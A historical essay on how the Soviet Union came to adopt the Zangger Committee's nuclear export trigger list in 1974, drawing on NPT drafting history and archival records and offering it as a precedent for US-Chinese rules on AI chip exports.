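# Soviet participation in nuclear export control groups as a precedent for US and Chinese chip suppliers

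## Nuclear export rules and the two supplier groups

Nuclear export controls are the conditions that governments set when companies under their jurisdiction sell reactors, nuclear fuel or related equipment abroad. They are meant to let other countries buy nuclear power without gaining the means to make nuclear weapons. Two informal groups of supplier states set the common rules. The Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began as secret talks in London in 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted the rules of both groups in the middle of the Cold War. Their agreement may be a useful precedent for the United States and China, which are now rival suppliers of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and have no common rules for selling them to other countries.

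### How a power programme can lead to a bomb

Reactors and bombs both run on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and use the same few materials. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can be used to make a bomb, and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot. Many power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need around 90 per cent. Enrichment raises this share, commonly by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same process can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material.

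Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 is already done by the time it reaches the 4 per cent used in reactor fuel. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. This count ignores losses and is a crude measure of the work.

The other route is plutonium, which virtually every working reactor makes. It stays in the spent fuel, among highly radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant extracts it by chopping up the fuel, dissolving the pieces in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing has a civil purpose, since plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. But if the operator takes the fuel out of the reactor after only a short time, its plutonium is especially good for weapons.

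A country with only a reactor still needs enrichment or reprocessing, which diplomats call sensitive technology, to make a bomb. In *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko (2007) counted 14 countries that were running or building enrichment plants and eight with reprocessing plants or projects, and thought the link between having such plants and trying to build weapons "extremely strong". The link is not perfect, since Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were all on the enrichment list and none of them has a bomb.

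India showed how the plutonium route works. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, CIRUS, for peaceful use. The reactor came with no international inspection, partly because the two countries made the deal before an inspecting agency existed (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and on 18 May 1974 set off what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

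### What safeguards can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, and its accounting and inspection are called safeguards. A state under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The agency tracks the material and monitors the plants so that outsiders have a chance of noticing if plutonium or uranium goes missing.

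Safeguards can detect diversion but cannot stop it. They also cover what the state has declared, and as Anthony and colleagues point out, even a full account of a declared plant may not reveal whether its owner means it for electricity or for weapons. Iraq had accepted safeguards, but inspectors found its enrichment experiments only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 North Korea left the treaty that required it to accept safeguards, and by its own statements it made weapons with plutonium from a reactor ostensibly acquired for research.

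Safeguards may cover only an imported reactor and the material that passes through it, or they may be "full-scope safeguards", which cover every nuclear activity in the country. Under the narrower kind, a government that accepts inspectors at a foreign-built reactor can run another of its own design, with its own uranium, uninspected and without breaking any promise.

### What Article III.2 left open

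The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, closes that gap for its members. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and, under Article III.1, accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises their right to nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

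India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and so had promised nothing under it. Article III.2 covers them by restricting their suppliers. The official text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, commits each party not to provide certain goods to any state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. These goods are nuclear materials, which the IAEA's founding statute had already defined, and equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material, a term that includes plutonium and enriched uranium.

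The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". Some items clearly qualify, such as remote-controlled machines for chopping up irradiated fuel, which nobody buys for any other purpose. But a reactor also contains pumps, tubes, steel and graphite, and a government that wanted to help its exporters could decide that most of these were ordinary industrial goods. A buyer who wanted to avoid inspections would then order from whichever country read the words most loosely. The suppliers foresaw this undercutting, in which a seller wins a sale by asking for weaker conditions than a competitor does. In a paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) recalled that its founders had wanted rules that met Article III.2 "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

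A second ambiguity had larger consequences. Article III.2 requires "the safeguards required by this article", and those in Article III.1 are full-scope, so it could be read as forbidding sales to any state outside the treaty that kept even one plant closed to inspectors. The committee chose the narrower reading, in which safeguards apply only to the goods supplied and the material produced with them.

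### A pressure vessel and three conditions

The committee addressed the problem of definition by drawing up a list, known as the trigger list because an item on it "triggers" safeguards in the country that receives it. The buyer of a listed item must promise not to use the material for any nuclear explosive, the material must come under IAEA safeguards, and the buyer may re-export the goods only on the same terms.

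The first published version of the rules, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), is short enough to explain through one example sale. If a steelmaker in a supplier country wants to sell a reactor pressure vessel, the heavy metal container that holds the core, to a state outside the NPT, the steelmaker applies to its own government for an export licence.

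Officials first look for the item on the list. Entry 2.1.2 covers metal vessels made to contain a reactor core and withstand the pressure of the coolant. It also covers major parts, and under a clarifying note even the top plate counts on its own, so the steelmaker cannot avoid the controls by shipping the vessel in pieces. The list excludes reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, so a vessel for one of those might be exempt.

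Because the vessel is listed, the supplier's government now makes the sale conditional on the buyer's government keeping any nuclear material the reactor uses or produces out of nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Without the quoted words, a buyer could call its bomb peaceful, as India did.

Next, before it grants the licence, the exporting government must satisfy itself that the sale will fall under a safeguards agreement between the buyer and the IAEA. This mainly provides a check on the fuel. Inspectors have little interest in a steel reactor vessel once it is in place, but a weapons programme would want the uranium that goes into it and the plutonium that comes out.

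Finally, the government asks for assurances about resale. If the buyer later wants to sell the vessel to another state outside the treaty, that state must accept safeguards too. This condition also applies to buyers inside the NPT. They are already under full-scope safeguards, so the promise and the inspections add nothing for them, but the Zangger Committee expects them to apply the trigger list when they re-export.

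If all this is in order, the vessel ships. The rules had three weak points. The conditions applied only to the facility for which the vessel was intended, so the buyer's other nuclear plants were unaffected. The list also omitted the machine tools that could make a second vessel in the buyer's own country. These are dual-use items, meaning they have ordinary industrial uses, so they fall outside the phrase "especially designed or prepared". Finally, each exporting government alone decided whether its exports met the rules, because it had reserved "discretion as to interpretation and implementation".

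The 1974 list had other gaps. For reprocessing plants, it named only two pieces of equipment, the fuel-chopping machine and a type of tank for dissolving fuel safely. It covered coolant pumps only if they circulated liquid metal, and graphite only above 30 tonnes per buyer per year. Members have expanded the list many times since, most heavily in 1994, when they added detailed entries for several enrichment methods. The latest revision dates from November 2025.

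### Two groups without binding rules

Fifteen states took part in the Vienna meetings of 1971 to 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and the group became known by his name. The Soviet Union did not attend while they were writing the list and dealt with the matter through the United States. The members decided at the outset that the group would be informal and its decisions not legally binding. Once they agreed, each government declared in an exchange of notes that it would apply the terms through its own export laws, and most then wrote to the head of the IAEA to say so. Eight of the letters that arrived on 22 August 1974, including the Soviet and American ones, had the same wording.

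Article III.2 of the NPT legally binds every party to the treaty, and a party that sold a reactor without safeguards to a country outside the treaty would be in breach of it. The list is only an agreed interpretation of that article. A party that left a pump off its national list would break its commitment to the other members, but no court or inspectorate would be involved. France was not bound by the treaty in the 1970s because it joined only in 1992.

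The second group was formed largely because of France. After the Indian test, the United States wanted all the main suppliers to follow one set of rules, but France would not accept rules based on the NPT, which it had not signed. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany therefore began meeting separately in London in 1975. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, adopted the trigger list, applied it to sales to all states without nuclear weapons, whether or not they belonged to the NPT, and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Several of the seven also wanted to require full-scope safeguards of every buyer, but France refused. The group adopted that requirement only in 1992, when it also agreed on its first controls on dual-use items.

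The NSG has no secretariat and no general budget. According to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its guidelines are not legally binding and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Both groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to the rules, though it cannot stop another member's sale.

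| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Interprets Article III.2 of the NPT; its understandings are not binding | Not tied to any one treaty; its guidelines are a political commitment |
| What is listed | Nuclear material, and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | A very similar trigger list, the technology that goes with it, and a separate list of dual-use items |
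| Safeguards the buyer must accept | On the goods supplied and the material from them, for buyers outside the NPT | Full-scope, for all states without nuclear weapons, with narrow exceptions |
| Who belongs | 39 states, all of them parties to the NPT | 48 states: the same 39, with Brazil, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia |

The two groups overlap heavily. Anthony and colleagues raised the idea of merging them and thought the obstacles were political. The Zangger Committee can present itself as the interpreter of a treaty that nearly every state has joined, while many developing countries have regarded the NSG as a cartel of the nuclear "haves".

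### CoCom and the nuclear groups

During the same years, the United States also belonged to the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which is easy to confuse with the nuclear supplier groups. Western allies used CoCom, which lasted until 1994, to restrict strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. Like the nuclear groups, it worked from lists and relied on each member's own export law.

CoCom was a group of allies who agreed to withhold goods from a rival that had no say in the rules. The nuclear groups included both rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and set terms for sales to third countries. The two superpowers were competing sellers, so the groups needed Soviet cooperation. If Washington imposed a condition that Moscow did not, customers would buy from Moscow instead. Unlike CoCom's members, the nuclear suppliers intended to keep selling, subject to inspections.

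France belonged to CoCom, but French officials said in 1975 that they did not want a similar regime for nuclear technology, according to records Stewart found in the British archives. They would only harmonise the rules, so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage from laxer terms.

The United States helped keep nuclear-related goods from the Soviet Union through CoCom, whose control list included them, while working out with Soviet officials what other countries could buy. Fifteen governments backed the guidelines that the IAEA published in 1978. Nine belonged to CoCom, and four others, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, were among the countries whose imports CoCom was set up to restrict.

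## US and Soviet nuclear exports before 1971

Before 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union set their own terms for nuclear exports. The United States sold mainly to allies and friendly governments, while the Soviet Union mostly helped other communist states, so they seldom competed for customers. Both still had reasons to want common rules. The United States worried about losing sales and influence to suppliers with looser conditions. The Soviet Union feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and it had already helped China build a nuclear weapons industry before deciding to stop.

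### American exports and the Western Suppliers Group

Until 1953 the United States kept its atomic technology secret and did not try to sell it. That December President Eisenhower proposed, in a speech to the United Nations known as "Atoms for Peace", that the nuclear powers share material for civil use through an international agency. Washington then declassified information about atomic energy, and exports gradually followed. According to Howlett's *EURATOM Nuclear Safeguards and the International Debate over Nuclear Export Controls*, the United States dominated the nuclear export markets of the 1950s and 1960s, and France, West Germany and Japan did not seriously challenge it until the 1970s.

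The United States did not expect to maintain its conditions on nuclear exports alone. Most American, Canadian and British supply agreements of the 1950s gave the seller a right to impose safeguards, and these governments saw that they would be at a disadvantage if other sellers did not require the same. Officials from the three countries, Australia and South Africa met in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959 to discuss this. Britain's Atomic Energy Office issued their conclusions in a secret paper, *Safeguards on Nuclear Exports* (1959).

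The officials spoke of "trigger" items fifteen years before the Zangger Committee published its list. Their own list had four main entries: natural uranium, fissile material, reactors, and equipment "specially designed" for enrichment. They thought it impractical to control reactor components one by one, since most were standard industrial goods. Exporting a reprocessing plant would not have triggered safeguards. The officials disagreed over heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. South Africa, which planned to produce it, would not commit itself until it knew what Norway, India and Egypt intended to do.

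They also wanted to exempt small sales. Canada and the United States favoured a limit of ten short tons of natural uranium per buyer, counting purchases from all suppliers over the years, in lots of no more than 250 pounds. That was more than the seven short tons the officials estimated as the smallest load for a natural-uranium reactor. A buyer could have collected seven tons in 56 purchases, restricted only by a promise not to use the uranium as reactor fuel.

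The officials wanted to gain time, in the hope that East and West would eventually agree on wider controls, and did not claim that their system would be foolproof. Each of the five governments reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if the Western suppliers could not agree on a common policy. The next step was to approach France. The officials also thought it "highly desirable" for the Soviet Union to apply comparable safeguards if it became a significant exporter to the non-communist world, because otherwise it would gain "a considerable advantage in the cold war".

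Western suppliers took up the same problem in the 1960s in what became known as the Western Suppliers Group. Stewart traces its first meeting to India's search for a power reactor, which prompted the United States to call the suppliers together. The group met in secret at first, and some members, including South Africa, were dismayed when the meetings became public. The suppliers came to share an understanding of the risks but adopted no common controls, because France insisted on deciding exports case by case. As a result, France's competitors could not know in advance whether it would undercut them.

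### Soviet aid to China

Soviet nuclear aid to China began with an offer Nikita Khrushchev made in Beijing in October 1954, while he was still fighting rivals for the Soviet leadership. Mao Zedong asked him for help with a nuclear programme. Khrushchev suggested that China rely on Soviet protection, then offered a small research reactor. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, concludes that he wanted Mao's backing at home and did not yet intend to help with weapons.

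Soviet nuclear aid to China grew quickly. In January 1955 the two governments agreed to prospect for uranium in China together, with the Soviet Union buying whatever ore China did not need. On 27 April they signed another agreement, under which Soviet specialists would help design and build a heavy-water research reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. The Soviet Union would also supply the fuel and train the staff. Like Canada's agreement to supply a reactor to India, this one was made before the IAEA existed.

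From May 1957 a Soviet team worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. Shen and Xia report that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the team's leader arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though with such rapid growth many of them must have had little training. With Soviet help the Chinese also obtained a small amount of plutonium from a heavy-water reactor. The work was officially peaceful, but Mao had intended from the start to use it as the basis for a weapons programme.

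The Soviet Union stopped limiting its nuclear assistance to China to peaceful uses in 1957. In June Khrushchev defeated an attempt to remove him, and Mao promptly declared his support. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on "new technology for national defense", which extended Soviet assistance to uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles. The Soviet Union also promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb. No American export in the period covered here provided comparable assistance.

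Relations between China and the Soviet Union soured within a year. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and it later failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. In June 1959 the Soviet Union decided not to send the model bomb, and its last nuclear advisers had left China by August 1960.

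Historians disagree about the reason for the withdrawal. Victor Gobarev argued that Khrushchev came to see a real possibility that Mao would use the weapons against the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia put more weight on the general decline in relations and on Khrushchev's fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with a bomb. Soviet officials had grounds for that fear. According to a Wilson Center publication, the Chinese ambassador told a Soviet official in early 1955 that China could survive the loss of "100 million men or more" in an American nuclear attack. But Soviet diplomats compiled such remarks after the advisers had left, so the remarks may have served to justify the withdrawal as much as to cause it.

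The Soviet withdrawal delayed many Chinese projects, some for lack of equipment and others for lack of designs, but it came too late to prevent China from testing its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Moscow had relied on China's goodwill. When that failed, Moscow could stop deliveries, but China kept the knowledge it had already been taught.

### Reactors and fuel for other clients

The Soviet government announced the offer of reactors to China on 17 January 1955 as part of a programme that also promised several Eastern European countries research reactors, accelerator designs and fissile material. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a Joint Institute of Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. By 1970 Egypt, Iraq, Yugoslavia and North Korea also had Soviet research reactors.

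The Soviet Union was slower to export power reactors. The first outside the country, a 70-megawatt plant at Rheinsberg in East Germany, started up in 1966. Moscow generally supplied the enriched fuel for these reactors and took back the spent fuel, so the customer did not need an enrichment plant and had no plutonium to separate. Spent fuel from research reactors, however, often stayed in the client country for decades.

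The practice was very different from Soviet aid to China, where Soviet specialists had helped to extract plutonium. It could work without international inspectors as long as the customer depended on Moscow for fuel, as the Eastern European allies did. But it gave the Soviet Union no leverage over countries that bought elsewhere, and West Germany, the country that worried it most, was in NATO.

### West Germany and the drafting of the NPT

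In the early 1960s the NATO allies were discussing a multilateral nuclear force, under which several members, including West Germany, would share ownership of nuclear weapons. Moscow regarded this as a way for West Germany to acquire the bomb. It had made the same charge in 1956 and 1957 against Euratom, the atomic energy community that West Germany and five other Western European countries were then setting up. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet negotiating team, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the main Soviet aims in the treaty talks were to stop the NATO force and deny West Germany nuclear weapons.

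He was describing his own side's success, and his account favors that side. He remembers no serious disagreement between Soviet ministries and blames most of the delay on Bonn and the other Euratom governments. Other sources, however, provide evidence of Soviet concern about West Germany. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary in September 1966 that a senior Soviet atomic official had called West Germany his country's "main concern". A policy paper that the Politburo approved in January 1967 also made keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany a central aim in disarmament.

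By the summer of 1966 Washington was losing interest in the NATO force, and that September the Soviet and American foreign ministers set up a joint working group in New York. The group soon disagreed over whether to explicitly ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to military alliances. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban, but President Johnson refused, partly to avoid humiliating the Germans.

By December the United States and the Soviet Union had settled on a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out transfers to a NATO force without naming it. The United States could still keep its own weapons on allied territory and consult its allies about their use. The Soviet Union neither endorsed nor contested the American reading on these points. It also had an interest in being able to station weapons in Warsaw Pact countries.

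Moscow also accepted an American proposal to ban "other nuclear explosive devices", including any for peaceful purposes. Soviet officials knew that China would denounce the treaty as collusion with the United States. The foreign ministry judged that the benefits outweighed this drawback and told the party leadership that ten countries, including India and Sweden, could soon begin to produce nuclear weapons. It singled out West Germany as especially dangerous.

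### Who would inspect the Euratom countries

At first, neither superpower had strong views about compulsory inspection. The American draft treaty of August 1965 only asked the parties to cooperate in applying safeguards, and the Soviet draft of the following month did not mention them. But Moscow had supported the IAEA's safeguards system that year, and by late 1966 both governments accepted that states without nuclear weapons should submit to inspection. The Soviet Union's conditions were that no inspectors enter its territory and that Euratom receive no special status.

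The second condition held up Article III for a year. Euratom had its own inspectors, and its members had set it up partly to keep foreigners out of their plants and reduce the risk of industrial espionage. A French atomic official had told Seaborg in 1964 that France objected to the IAEA because its inspectors might come "from any country, like Russia". The United States had sent Euratom enriched uranium since 1958 without involving the IAEA, so Washington wanted the treaty to accept "equivalent" safeguards. Moscow saw this as letting West Germany and its partners inspect themselves.

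Many American officials privately agreed. A White House staff member warned that other regions would copy the idea and set up a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Washington had to weigh this argument against its allies' objections. In March 1967 it proposed giving Euratom up to three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. West Germany rejected the plan, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, found it acceptable.

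The compromise came out of informal talks in Switzerland in mid-1967, when Timerbaev suggested to George Bunn, the American agency's chief lawyer, that states could conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together with others. The Soviet team had found a model in the recent treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Euratom could then negotiate as a group and keep its own inspectors, while the IAEA checked their reports and carried out its own inspections. Timerbaev's account of this episode relies on Bunn's memoirs, so he is not the only source for his role in it.

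The two delegations then had to persuade their own governments. The Americans sent the text to Washington as the "Roschin plan", after the chief Soviet negotiator, and the Soviets sent the same text to Moscow as the "Foster plan". The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador discussed the text with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and each man called it the other side's plan.

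In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with Article III, on safeguards, left blank. President Johnson pressed the West German chancellor in December, and the complete draft followed on 18 January 1968. Timerbaev quotes a French journalist who judged that the Soviet Union had "come out on top". The Soviet Union had made the IAEA responsible for checking West Germany, but Euratom kept its inspectorate, and by Timerbaev's own account the IAEA began to apply safeguards in the Euratom countries only in 1978.

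### An export rule without a list

The clause on exports, Article III.2, caused far less trouble. The New York working group had agreed to it in principle by the end of 1966, when the dispute over Euratom was just beginning. It imposed no inspectors on either superpower, and both could regard its requirements as being in their own interest. Soviet negotiators insisted that it also cover sales to countries outside the treaty, since otherwise a government that refused to join could buy on easier terms than one that joined.

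Timerbaev says that the negotiators left out a list of controlled items because agreeing on one would have greatly delayed Article III and possibly the whole treaty. He also recalls that the narrower reading of the clause, which the Zangger Committee later chose, was the common understanding at first.

When the treaty came into force in March 1970, it required the United States and the Soviet Union to put safeguards on their nuclear exports, but they had not yet agreed which equipment this requirement covered.

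## How the Soviet Union accepted the trigger list, 1971–1974

Soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, other suppliers began to write the trigger list it lacked. The Soviet Union stayed away while fifteen other governments wrote the list in Vienna, although histories of the Zangger Committee often count it as a participant from 1971. Moscow sent its comments through American diplomats and adopted the finished rules by letter in August 1974.

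### Fifteen governments and two memoranda

The Zangger Committee's *History* dates its meetings from 1971, but an Australian official put the first one in June 1970. In *Submission from Cumes to Bowen*, Cumes (1972) asked his minister to approve Australian membership and described an informal group of Western "supplier" countries that met two or three times a year and charged no fees. He named thirteen members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Australia had observed the February 1972 meeting, and the Committee had said it would welcome Australia and South Africa as full participants. Adding those two makes fifteen countries, not including the Soviet Union.

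Cumes argued for joining largely on commercial grounds, because a seat would let Australia check that competitors were not winning customers with weaker safeguards. The members, some of which had not yet joined the NPT, were working on what he called a "gentleman's agreement", which left each government free to demand more of its buyers than the agreed terms required.

In 1972 the members agreed on two memoranda, which match the two halves of Article III.2. Memorandum A covers uranium, thorium and plutonium but exempts small sales. A government could disregard its exports to a country if, over twelve months, they totaled less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium, a tonne of depleted uranium or thorium, or 50 grams of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. At that rate, a buyer would have needed almost thirteen years to collect from one seller the seven short tons of natural uranium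 that Western officials in 1959 thought was the smallest load for a reactor. However, the memorandum did not limit a buyer's combined purchases from different sellers.

Memorandum B, which covers equipment and non-nuclear materials, contains the trigger list. The Committee included reactor components and reprocessing plants, which the officials of 1959 had left out. Besides pressure vessels, it listed control rods, high-pressure fuel tubes and machines that can change a reactor's fuel while it is running. These machines let an operator remove fuel early, as a weapons programme would want, without shutting the reactor down. The list also covered fuel fabrication plants, enrichment equipment, and heavy water in amounts above about a tonne per buyer per year. It would have covered both the Canadian reactor and the American heavy water that India had used to make its plutonium.

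The consensus of 1972 did not settle every entry. In February 1973 the members were still discussing how to define graphite for nuclear use.

### Britain's case for a short list

Britain pressed for as few items as possible. In a 1979 review of the negotiations, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991*, held in Foreign Office files, British officials recalled that Britain had wanted a list of sensitive items that were easy to identify and essential to a reactor's operation. Complete reactors and their main components met this test, but primary coolant pumps and casks for shipping spent fuel did not. Since the published list includes pumps for liquid metal, the exclusion of pumps must have applied to those in ordinary water-cooled reactors.

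Zirconium shows why ease of identification mattered. Reactor builders use its alloys for fuel tubes, but the metal also has non-nuclear uses. According to *Pages 53-55 from FCO 551200* (2023), Britain opposed listing zirconium because officials would find it hard to tell which use a shipment was for. The question had practical consequences in India, which was building a reactor at Madras. The United States had decided not to supply nuclear-grade zirconium to states without nuclear weapons unless they accepted safeguards. The British official who reported this decision asked for an inquiry into whether Britain had supplied any components for the reactor, but he wanted the suppliers to put the Zangger rules into force before trying to extend them.

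Britain got only part of what it wanted. The published list covers zirconium tubes made for reactors, in quantities above 500 kilograms, if they contain less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium. Hafnium occurs naturally with zirconium and absorbs neutrons, so manufacturers remove it for reactor use. An official could therefore have a shipment tested, which partly met the British objection. Zirconium in other forms stayed off the list.

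These disputes seem to have been mild. I. T. Manley, head of the Atomic Energy Division at Britain's Department of Energy, went through the old papers for the 1979 review. In his covering letter, *Pages 20-21 from FCO 96991* (2023), he reported that the Committee had discussed only a few items, broadly agreed on them and excluded two. It had never considered the "grey area" goods that worried British officials by 1979.

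### Soviet comments through Washington

The members wanted the Soviet Union to accept the rules too, and they postponed meetings to leave time for talks with Soviet representatives. A British official named Garrett wrote in a letter before the Committee's meeting of 12 February 1973 that Moscow had expressed sympathy for the work but had raised minor technical difficulties and had reservations about associating itself with some of the conclusions (*Pages 61-63 from FCO 551200*, 2023). Moscow had still not replied, and Garrett wanted the Soviet authorities to know that the members were disappointed.

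According to a British message from Moscow, *Page 60 from FCO 551200* (2023), Soviet officials suggested continuing to discuss the Committee's future bilaterally with the Americans, who favoured a different approach.

The record of the February meeting, *Pages 13-17 from FCO 551200* (2023), lists the same fifteen countries as before. The archive's summary dates the meeting to 1975, but the record is in a file for 1973, alongside letters preparing for it. The chairman had spoken to Soviet representatives in Mexico City but still had no official reaction from Moscow. The American delegate reported signs of political and technical progress. A British note on the meeting, *Page 29 from FCO 551200* (2023), gives more weight to possible movement from Moscow than to small advances in the positions of Switzerland, Australia and Austria.

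American and Soviet officials discussed the list on 26 and 27 February and again on 1 March. The Americans wanted the Soviet side, which included an official named Shmelev, to accept the proposals in a 1972 Committee paper. Soviet officials instead presented their own list of items that they thought required safeguards under Article III.2. They asked for clarification of some of the Committee's entries and proposed additional ones. The American report, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200*, and a British account, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 551200*, both mention the proposed additions. The archive's summaries do not name them, so it is unclear whether any entry in the final list began as a Soviet request.

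The Soviet Union was therefore asking for a longer list, while Britain had argued for a shorter one. The Americans replied that the list was a compromise and pointed to France's position. The Soviet request suggests some restraint, because a government that meant to undercut its competitors would have wanted fewer items. But Moscow sold mostly to its own allies and had few sales to lose, which weakens that evidence.

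Soviet officials did not want to discuss the list with the whole group and preferred to exchange written comments. They told the Americans that they did not plan to attend the Committee's next meeting, on 19 March, but might consider meeting a group of other nuclear exporters later. The Committee's members learned the Soviet position from an American report that the secretary distributed.

The two sides also discussed the agreements under which the IAEA inspects buyers outside the NPT. Soviet officials supported "model provisions" for new agreements but wanted to draft them informally, to avoid a divisive debate and formal vote in the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body. The agency's staff could instead insist on the provisions whenever they negotiated a new agreement.

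More than a year later the Soviet Union still seems to have been outside the Committee. On 6 June 1974 the Australian Embassy in Vienna (1974) reported a lunchtime discussion about whether to invite India, including a suggestion that members could try to bring India in as a supplier, "as with French and Russians". This passing remark is thin evidence, but it agrees with the attendance record of 1973 and the Soviet refusal that March. The surviving records do not date the first meeting that Soviet delegates attended, but they suggest it took place after June 1974, when the list was already complete.

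### The letters of August 1974

India's nuclear test in May 1974 ended the delay. At the lunch in Vienna, everyone except the South Africans seemed to agree that the Committee should act on the existing list as soon as possible. They did not want to reopen it or to invite India, which might have sided with France and gained some legitimacy for its explosion. The United States had decided there was no use waiting any longer for the French, but Britain still wanted to give France's new government a chance to reply.

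On 22 August ten governments wrote to the head of the IAEA. Two more did so in September, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). All twelve accepted the same two memoranda, though some added their own statements.

| Date in 1974 | Governments | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States | An identical letter adopting the memoranda in light of their commitment under Article III.2 |
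| 22 August | Britain and Denmark | An additional letter on trade within the European Community |
| 22 August | The United States | An additional letter noting that it already required safeguards on more items than the list contained |
| 22 August | West Germany and the Netherlands | A letter adopting the memoranda without mentioning a commitment under Article III.2, and with the same point about Community trade |
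| 16 and 19 September | Poland and East Germany | The same letter as the first eight |
| 3 October | The United States and the Soviet Union | Separate letters explaining their positions |

The Soviet letter of 22 August matched the other seven word for word. The Soviet government had "decided to act in this context in accordance with the attached memoranda", and it added no reservation. Britain, Denmark and the United States qualified or supplemented their letters that day.

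The Soviet Union also moved faster than many of the states that had written the rules. Only eight of the fifteen drafting governments wrote to the IAEA in August. By late October the IAEA had published no letter from the other seven: Austria, Belgium, Italy, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland (the chairman's country). Finland and the Soviet Union had not been among the fifteen, but both wrote on the first day.

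The United States and the Soviet Union dated their October letters the same day, and the IAEA received both on 7 October, which suggests that the two governments coordinated them. In its letter, the United States first said it would keep supplying Euratom members under existing contracts because it expected their safeguards agreement with the IAEA, signed in April 1973, to come into force soon. It then restated its view that its cooperation agreements ruled out using American supplies in any nuclear explosive device, and added that future cooperation depended on buyers continuing to respect this view. American representatives had already put the view on record at the IAEA's board in March 1972 and again in June 1974, less than a month after the Indian test.

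The Soviet letter added no items and no new conditions of sale. Moscow affirmed that it was observing Article I of the NPT, which forbids helping a state without nuclear weapons to make a bomb or any other nuclear explosive device, and that this ban applied to everything Article III.2 covers. It then urged the Euratom countries that had signed the NPT, including West Germany, to complete their accession as quickly as possible and bring their agreement with the IAEA into force. On Euratom, the Americans explained why deliveries would continue, while the Soviet Union pressed for the inspections it had sought since the 1960s.

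### Why letters suited a rival

The Committee's members chose to adopt the list through notes among themselves and parallel letters to the IAEA, a looser method than a treaty with signatures and ratification. A government could send the letter without being a member of the Committee, as the Soviet Union and Finland did. Joining the Committee requires an invitation and, according to the FAS, an American science policy organisation, a confidential exchange of notes with every existing member.

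The letter let the Soviet Union accept the rules without joining a group of Western suppliers or signing a document with them. Formally, Moscow was informing an international agency to which it already belonged of its own decision. This fits the preference for written exchanges and informal procedures that Soviet officials had expressed in 1973. The evidence for their thinking comes from American and British reports, which contain the Soviet officials' requests but little about their reasons.

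The Ford Library Museum's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, an American issues paper from late 1974, similarly described the trigger list as something "we and they had already agreed to through the IAEA in Vienna".

The method also suited West Germany and the Netherlands, which had signed the NPT but were not yet parties to it. They could adopt the same conditions as the Soviet Union without referring to a treaty commitment.

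The promises had identical wording and the memoranda gave exact quantities, so each government could see that its competitors had accepted the same terms, down to the weight of a zirconium order. It could not see how they applied those terms when they issued licences. The letters contained no procedure for handling disputes or checking exports. They also set no duration, so a government could presumably have abandoned the list by sending another letter, although any party to the NPT would still have been bound by Article III.2.

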